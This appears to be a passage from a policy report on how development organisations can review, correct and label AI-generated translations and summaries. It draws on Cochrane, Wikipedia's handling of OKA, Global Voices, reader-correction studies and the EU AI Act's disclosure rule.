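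Cochrane has the most useful guidance for translators of research. It requires that a person with enough knowledge of the language and the subject post-edit every AI translation. Software checks numbers, punctuation and terminology, and people check more closely any passages that are high-risk or that the translation software marks as uncertain. Abstracts, plain language summaries, conclusions and key clinical terms count as high-risk because errors there could mislead readers or damage credibility. Translators also record recurring errors, which would give Cochrane some of the data it needs to estimate p.

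Cochrane also tells teams not to use AI if they lack the time or resources for proper post-editing, or if an earlier assessment found persistent problems with a particular language or type of content. Many organisations instead turn to AI because they are short of time. Following the rule may mean that Cochrane's volunteers leave some reviews untranslated, but a mistranslated conclusion about a treatment could be worse than no translation.

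English Wikipedia concentrates on who does the checking. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* reports that editors may no longer use AI to write or rewrite articles, but may use it to help with translation if they are fluent enough in both languages to catch errors. This is a sensible minimum, but fluent editors may still not check the translation. OKA had a plan for quality control, but according to Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, Wikipedia's editors found translations that OKA's contributors had clearly published without review.

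In September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on multilingualism that accepts AI and machine translation on condition of rigorous human supervision, according to Gabon Media Time's *OIF : adoption de la biennale sur le multilinguisme par les Nations Unies*. The resolution had 103 co-sponsors and passed by consensus, which may have been easier because countries can interpret "rigorous" differently. Whether rigorous supervision requires a second reader matters a great deal in services where many translators now revise their own work.

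The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2025) recorded that UN managers had already adopted a general framework for the responsible use of AI. The board has since endorsed a Framework for a Model Policy on AI in language services. The main public account of the language framework comes from Abdellaoui, a critic. She writes that it encourages managers to consult staff and acknowledges a risk of "de-professionalization", but guarantees nothing on staffing or workload. She also argues that uniform productivity standards penalise translators whose languages AI handles less well. The cost model supports this last argument, because a higher p justifies a longer check and so fewer pages a day.

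Development banks and evaluation offices do not appear to have published rules this specific for their own translations and summaries. K4DD's instructions to its researchers are probably the nearest equivalent in evidence work, but they prohibited AI-generated text altogether, so levels of review were unnecessary.

### Refusing AI text

Some publishers have decided that no level of review is enough. Global Voices, a multilingual news site that relies on volunteers, refuses to publish articles, translations or illustrations made entirely or mainly with generative AI. Earlier, Global Voices (2023) thought that some AI technology might make its work more efficient and help it engage readers. The present policy dates from March 2025, when Global Voices (2025) gave trust as one of its main reasons for limiting AI. Language models are not built to be factual, so a news site that relied on them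 would risk losing its readers' confidence.

Good reviewers could answer much of this objection by finding and correcting false statements. They can do less about the other main reason in the Global Voices policy. The site argues that models favour the most common material in their training data, and so push writing towards sameness and erase the less-heard voices that it exists to publish. A reviewer might approve a hundred accurate translations that are each a little blander than the original. The harm appears only across the whole collection, and neither p nor L includes it.

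Global Voices also objects to AI's environmental impact, the use of authors' and illustrators' work without permission, and the poor pay and conditions of people who help train the models. Human review does not remove any of these harms. In the example, an unreviewed AI translation of a low-stakes text is $265 cheaper than a human one. A publisher that still chooses a paid translator is acting as though avoiding these harms were worth at least $265 a text. Global Voices gives up less than that when its translators are volunteers, so the policy would be more expensive for an agency that pays for every page.

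The policy is hard to enforce because, as Global Voices accepts, no software can reliably identify AI text and many writing programs now have AI built in. The site lets translators look up words in an online translator and writers use a spell checker. If a submission shows signs of heavier use, editors may review it strictly, ask for a rewrite, reject it or remove it after publication, though they will sometimes suspect the wrong person. The site acknowledges that AI is especially convenient for people writing in a second language, a group that includes many of the contributors it wants to hear from.

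The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that works on internet access and rights, has a milder rule: it may decline work that is entirely or mostly AI-generated, but decides case by case. Because many of its authors don't write in their first language, APC also offers proofreading, which gives them some of the help they might otherwise seek from a chatbot. *Don’t ask AI, ask a peer* (Global Voices, 2026) presents the Global Voices and APC policies together, as an attempt to value human creativity without imposing a ban. This is a reasonable choice for publishers whose main product is a person's own account of events, but the case for it is much weaker for a notice about clinic opening hours.

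### Matching review to stakes and verifiability

In the cost model, the stakes are the loss L, and verifiability depends on both c and d. A text is easy to check if someone available can find most of its errors for much less than the cost of doing the work by hand. If reviewing a hard-to-check text costs $200 and finds 40% of errors, reviewed AI output is never the best choice. The agency would publish the AI output unreviewed if L is below about $1,970 and pay a translator if L is higher.

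Texts that are hard to check therefore do not always warrant more checking. Reviewing them can waste money when the stakes are low, and when the stakes are higher, the difficulty is a reason to have a person do the work from the start. The table below applies this to the tasks that development organisations commonly give to AI. Any text with a dose, a deadline or an emergency instruction belongs in the bottom row, even if past errors in similar texts did little harm.

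| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | No review of each text, but a regular sample. Examples: blog titles, summaries of internal emails | No review of each text, but a label, a link to the original and an occasional sample by an outside reader. Example: a general blog post in a language that no colleague reads |
| Medium stakes | One full check against the source. Example: a newsletter summary of the agency's own evaluation, checked by its author | Human work, with AI only for searching or a first overview. Example: a brief on disputed evidence from many sources |
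| High stakes | A full check, then another by a second specialist. Example: the targets and budget in a grant proposal | Human work, then a full check by a second specialist. Example: a leaflet on medicine doses in Fongbe |

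## Corrections by readers and responsibility for the text

If an organisation publishes a text without review, only readers can find its errors. Reader correction means the error reports that readers send after publication, outside any formal review. The organisation spends almost nothing on it until a report arrives, and readers sometimes find errors that every reviewer missed. But a reader's report prevents harm only if several conditions are met.

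### From error to correction

A reader has to notice that a passage looks odd, be sure that it is wrong, take the trouble to report it, and find a channel they can use. The organisation then has to correct the text before most of the harm occurs. The table gives invented probabilities for a translated clinic leaflet for parents and a blog on school meals read mostly by economists, each with one consequential error. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

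| Step | Leaflet for parents | Blog for economists |
|---|---|---|
| A reader notices something odd | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The reader is sure it is wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The reader decides to report it | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The reader finds a usable channel | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The organisation acts in time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All five happen | 0.4% | 16% |

Even with expert readers, the error does its full damage about five times in six. If the agency printed a phone number on the leaflet and dealt with every call the same day, it might raise the chances of a usable channel and of timely action to 0.9 each. The leaflet's overall chance of a timely correction would still be only 2.4%, because few parents would suspect an error. A larger readership doesn't help much if everyone misses the error for the same reason. For example, ten thousand parents can read a fluent instruction to give "five spoonfuls" without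 any of them knowing that the English version had "5 ml".

A correction may also come after some of the loss has occurred. Applicants lost 2,400 hours in thirty days because the cash registration page gave the wrong address. A correction after three days would have saved 90% of that time. If there was a 30% chance of such a correction, readers would prevent 27% of the loss on average.

If r is this share, the loss L in the cost model becomes (1 − r)L, and a review is worth paying for if pd(1 − r)L > c. For the French report, the review saved money when an error would cost more than $571. That threshold rises to about $680 with readers like the economists (r = 16%), but only by $2 with readers like the parents. An agency that doubles the threshold because it expects readers to report errors is assuming that they prevent half of all the harm.

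Strictly, r should cover only the errors that a reviewer would have caught. Readers who mainly report things that head office couldn't know, such as a road that floods in April, are very useful, but they don't make the review any less worthwhile.

### What readers can and cannot see

Readers of a translation usually can't compare it with the original. Most readers of a summary could check it against the study, but they use the summary to avoid reading the study. An official who has read only the five-sentence summary of the vaccination trial has no reason to ask about households without a phone.

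Readers are better at noticing errors about their own surroundings. A farmer knows if nobody in her district plants maize in the month a text recommends, and an applicant knows if the registration office moved last year. Readers can also tell when the language is garbled, as Yup'ik speakers could in Alaska. But they often discover an error only by acting on it. An applicant who finds the office locked learns that the web page is wrong, but she has already lost a morning. She may also hesitate to complain to an agency that is about to decide whether she gets a payment.

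There is still a good case for relying on readers in some places. Expert readers found the invented citations in Deloitte's Australian report after both the firm and the department had missed them. An online error can be corrected in a minute, whereas one in a printed book stays until the next edition. Requiring a review of every page would also prevent some useful pages from being published. Suppose an error in a French translation would cost $200, and the page has an expected cost of $45 without a review and $97 with one. If the page is worth $60 to its readers, publishing it unreviewed leaves them $15 better off, while reviewing it would cost more than the page is worth. A thousand such pages would bring a net benefit of $15,000 to readers who would otherwise have no French version.

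This argument holds even if readers report no errors (r = 0), because the pages are still worth publishing. Reader corrections improve them a little, but a text that needed a review still needs one unless r is very high.

### Complaints to newspapers

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured how often ten American daily newspapers made factual errors and corrected them. According to Slate, his team collected 3,600 local stories and contacted someone named in each who had firsthand knowledge of the events. About 69% completed a survey on the story's accuracy. Respondents found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those with a completed survey. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220 stories, just under 2%.

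In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier adds that these people, who knew the facts, had told the newspaper about the errors in only 130 of the stories, or about one in ten. Their complaints led to four corrections, or one for every 305 flawed stories. Many of those who did not complain considered the error too small to bother with. Others thought a correction would do little good or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

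These figures probably overstate the newspapers' failings somewhat. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong title or age, and Maier assumed that the people in the stories were right about the facts. The study is also about twenty years old, and a print newspaper had to find space for each correction in a later edition. Still, Maier cites survey research in which most American newspaper editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. A development organisation that has never counted how many of its detected errors are corrected may be just as confident that they all are.

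The number of corrections an organisation publishes depends heavily on how hard it looks for errors. After National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, and Slate attributes the increase to the paper's decision to invite reports by email and a free phone line. The *Washington Post* had let hundreds of correction requests pile up, some for years. A publisher with a long list of corrections may therefore be more accurate than one with none.

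Maier's survey also suggests an easy way to get more corrections. Only about a tenth of the people who knew of an error had reported it unprompted, but more than two-thirds of those he contacted answered his questions. A research group that summarises other people's papers could email each author the published summary and ask what is wrong with it. That would probably bring in far more corrections than a link at the bottom of the page, although some authors will only object that the summary understates their work.

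### Errors planted in Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the usual example of readers correcting a text quickly. In an early test, Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted several obscure errors, which he expected to survive for some time. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

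The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a harder test in late 2007, planting false statements in articles on philosophers. Wikipedia's editors often check all of a user's other changes after finding one bad edit, so he tried to make his edits hard to connect. Anderson (2008) reports in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* that editors corrected between a third and a half of the statements within 48 hours and marked others as needing a citation. The median correction took 2 hours 15 minutes. Editors still found 20–25% of the planted statements by tracing suspicious users, which may help explain why all of Halavais's errors disappeared so fast.

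The median can only describe the corrected statements, because at least half of all the statements were still there after two days. One of the uncorrected claims listed in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* was that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poetry under a pseudonym. Many readers of the article on Russell must know a good deal about him, but to reject the claim they would have had to be sure that no such book existed. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". He calls the earlier study's method crude, but the similarity of the results is reassuring.

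Older errors can last much longer. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research in which Wikipedia articles citing retracted scientific papers took a median of nearly four years to be corrected. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and considerably longer in the life and health sciences. One likely reason for the difference between two hours and four years is that a planted error arrives as a new edit, and many volunteers watch new edits. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia article doesn't change, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

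A development organisation's website has the same weakness. A brief may cite a study that is later discredited, or a notice may give a deadline that the government has since moved. The organisation also lacks most of what lets Wikipedia correct errors quickly. Visitors can't see which sentences are new, edit the page, or trace one bad passage to other work by the same translator. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls a colleague saying that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because it changed its culture and practices in response to worries about its accuracy. He notes that a tool like ChatGPT has no culture or practices in that sense. An organisation that publishes the tool's output has to supply them itself.

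### How Wikipedia's editors dealt with OKA

In 2026 Wikipedia's editors found errors in OKA's AI-assisted translations by checking citations. A draft on the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. 404 Media reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid singling out bad ones, and found more errors. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had whole paragraphs that cited sources on unrelated subjects.

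The editors decided not to ban OKA. Under their new rule, an OKA translator who has received four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification is blocked if anyone finds another example. Other editors may then presume that the translator's work should be removed, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove each sentence wrong before removing it.

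How strict the rule is depends on what share of failures people find. A translator who publishes five articles a week produces about 130 in six months, so four warnings would cover about 3% of them. If editors notice only one failure in ten, four warnings could mean 40 faulty articles, or nearly a third.

In *Ten thousand translated articles*, OKA's founder defends the programme by pointing out that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles, usually for only a small part of the article. He argues that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspensions.

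But a flag rate this low is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose readers flagged 80 articles, or 0.8%. They could have found 80 of 100 articles with invented citations, or 80 of 1,000, so the true error rate could be 1% or 10%. Deletions and suspensions don't show the true rate either, because they also depend on someone noticing the errors. The publicity does strengthen the founder's argument somewhat, since more editors must have looked at OKA's work after the dispute began. A better test would be to check every citation in 100 randomly chosen articles. This would turn up about ten bad articles if the true rate were 10%, and about one if it were 1%. Lebleu's spot check was a step in this direction, but it covered only a few articles from the top of a list, which is too few to give a rate.

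The dispute also raised the question of who is responsible for the text. OKA chooses the workflow, recommends the AI tools and pays the translators, but its founder describes them as independent editors who make their own editorial decisions, and the new penalties apply to them individually. A job posting offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for someone working full time. It listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size, although the founder says there is no fixed quota. In OKA's own evaluation, the average article took about nine hours, so five would take about 45 hours. Lebleu worried that unclear duties would put too much responsibility on contractors who lack an employee's protections.

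OKA's founder found the discussion messy and at times hostile, but accepts that Wikipedia's governance worked. It worked because volunteers who read both languages were willing to look up page numbers in old books. An aid agency can't count on anyone to check a leaflet in Fongbe that carefully.

### An owner, a channel and a log

GFDRR, a World Bank-managed fund for reducing disaster risk, has a web page for *Improving the Assessment of Disaster Risks to Strengthen Financial Resilience*, a report by the Government of Mexico and the World Bank. According to a notice on the page, AI helped to generate "this response", which may contain errors or biases, and readers should "verify all information before use". The report dates from Mexico's presidency of the G20 in 2012, long before today's language models, so the notice presumably refers to a summary or some other text on the page. The notice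 doesn't identify that text or tell readers where to report errors.

Like the disclaimers on automatic translations, the notice leaves the checking to readers, which may increase the total work. If 500 readers each spent ten minutes verifying a summary, they would spend 83 hours in total, while a colleague with the report open could check it once in two hours. In practice, most readers won't verify anything, and the few who find an error will have nobody to send it to.

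A working system starts with a named owner who has the authority to change the text or take it down. This should be someone who decides how much checking texts get, such as the head of communications. A freelance translator whom the agency gave half an hour a page would only take the blame for errors, without control over how much checking is done. Each web page also needs a link for reporting errors, in the language of that page. For a printed leaflet, a phone number that accepts voice messages may be better, since many people who speak Fongbe have never learned to write it.

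Someone also has to check from time to time that the channel for corrections works. RePEc, a catalogue of economics research, invites readers to correct its records of World Bank books. On its *World Bank Publications* page, however, RePEc notes beside the maintainer's name that the email address no longer seems valid, and asks readers to get the maintainer to update it. The records cover only details such as titles and abstracts, so the harm is small. But after a complaints officer leaves, an aid agency's cholera notice can easily end up with a contact address that no longer works.

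The owner should log each report with the date, the text, the language, the tool that produced it, the kind of error and the date of the correction. The deadline for correcting an error can depend on how much harm it does. Applicants lose 80 hours for every day the wrong address stays on the registration page, so the owner should take it down the same day and find the right one afterwards. A misspelt name in a blog can wait a week. Some reports will be wrong, and some people will use the channel to complain about true findings they dislike. If a minister's office asks for a correction to the results of an evaluation, the owner has to check the study, as she would for any other claim.

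Corrections need a date and a short description of what changed. Maier notes that some news organisations remove a faulty story from their websites without explanation. That protects later readers but doesn't help anyone who has already acted on the old version. A planner who copied "40,000 displaced" into a spreadsheet can fix it only if she learns that the report now has "40,000 affected". The owner should also correct the other language versions, and tell health workers about changes to a leaflet, because an online correction doesn't change the printed copies on clinic walls.

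The log is most valuable when it changes how the organisation reviews later texts. If a reader reports that a tool has translated "grant" as "loan", someone should search every text in that language for the same error. Three reports about dates in Dari notices within a month would be a reason to check all such notices in full. A month without reports is harder to interpret, because the texts may have been good, nobody may have read them, or the link may have been broken. The owner can rule out some of these explanations by sending a test report and asking a few readers what they understood.

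None of this costs much. An hour a week at $30 an hour comes to $1,560 a year, about as much as 20 reviews in the cost model. VoxDev, which has many readers who know its subject well, could add an error-reporting link in an afternoon.

### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act now requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

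The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. Matters of public interest include public services, health, the environment, and economic or scientific developments open to public debate, which covers most of what development organisations publish. Internal documents and private letters don't count as published. A label must be noticeable when the reader first sees the text, so one line in the website's terms of use isn't enough.

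For human review, the Commission requires a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and check the facts. Spell-checking, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. An AI-supported translation of a human-written article qualifies for the exception once a person has reviewed it. The reviewer presumably has to be able to read both languages, although the guidelines don't say so. The Commission also wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find, which would give readers somewhere to send corrections.

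The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that summer postponed a related duty, which applies to companies that supply AI tools, not to organisations that publish with them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form. Organisations don't have to label texts they published before 2 August, but they do have to label texts they generated before that date and publish after it.

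The duty covers organisations established in the EU, such as AFD, and those elsewhere if people in the EU use the output and the organisation foresaw this. A British charity that writes briefs for officials in Brussels would be covered. A Kenyan charity that writes for Kenyan farmers probably wouldn't, although Europeans can also read its website and the Commission interprets "foresaw" broadly. An organisation remains responsible when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control. If it commissions a text and has no say in whether or how the supplier uses AI, the duty doesn't fall on it, which gives agencies a perverse incentive not to ask their translation companies about AI.

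The Commission's guidance on who must comply doesn't mention UN bodies or the World Bank. Their founding treaties and related agreements give them legal immunities, so a European regulator would probably struggle to fine them. Other organisations that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million, or for businesses up to 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. Fines must be proportionate, so a small charity that forgets a label is unlikely to be fined anything close to these sums. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

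Organisations that want an accepted way to show compliance can also sign a voluntary code. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility.

The exception rewards organisations for checking their texts, which is clearly better than a notice that leaves the checking to readers. But it requires a review without specifying what share of errors the reviewer must catch. A reviewer who missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors did with AI replies, could satisfy it in good faith, and readers would then see no label. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a missing label, but an outsider is unlikely to know how long an editor spent checking the text.

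### Labels and trust

Experiments suggest that organisations have a reason to avoid labelling text as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports tests of such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and it arose because participants took the AI label to mean that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

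If so, a more specific label, such as "AI translated this page, and a nurse who speaks Swahili checked it on 3 March", should do less damage because it would correct the assumption. However, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less across 13 experiments, and that rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. Those experiments mostly concerned trust in a person, such as a professor or a job applicant, so the results may not apply to a leaflet. A finding by Toff and Simon in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* is more encouraging for research briefs. American readers trusted news with an AI label less, but listing the article's sources largely offset the loss.

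Some loss of trust is appropriate. Readers should be more careful with a text that nobody has checked, and a slightly suspicious reader may be more likely to notice and report an error. The loss is harmful when the text is correct and important, for example if a family ignores an accurate flood warning because of its label. None of these experiments included people who depend on aid or tested whether a label leads readers to report more errors.

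Concealing the use of AI is risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Deloitte disclosed its use of a language model in the Australian report only after a reader had found the invented citations. An agency worried about labelling its clinic leaflet would do better to pay a bilingual nurse to check it fully. If someone also takes editorial responsibility for the leaflet, it would then need no label under the Commission's guidelines. The agency could still tell parents that it had used AI and who had checked the dose.
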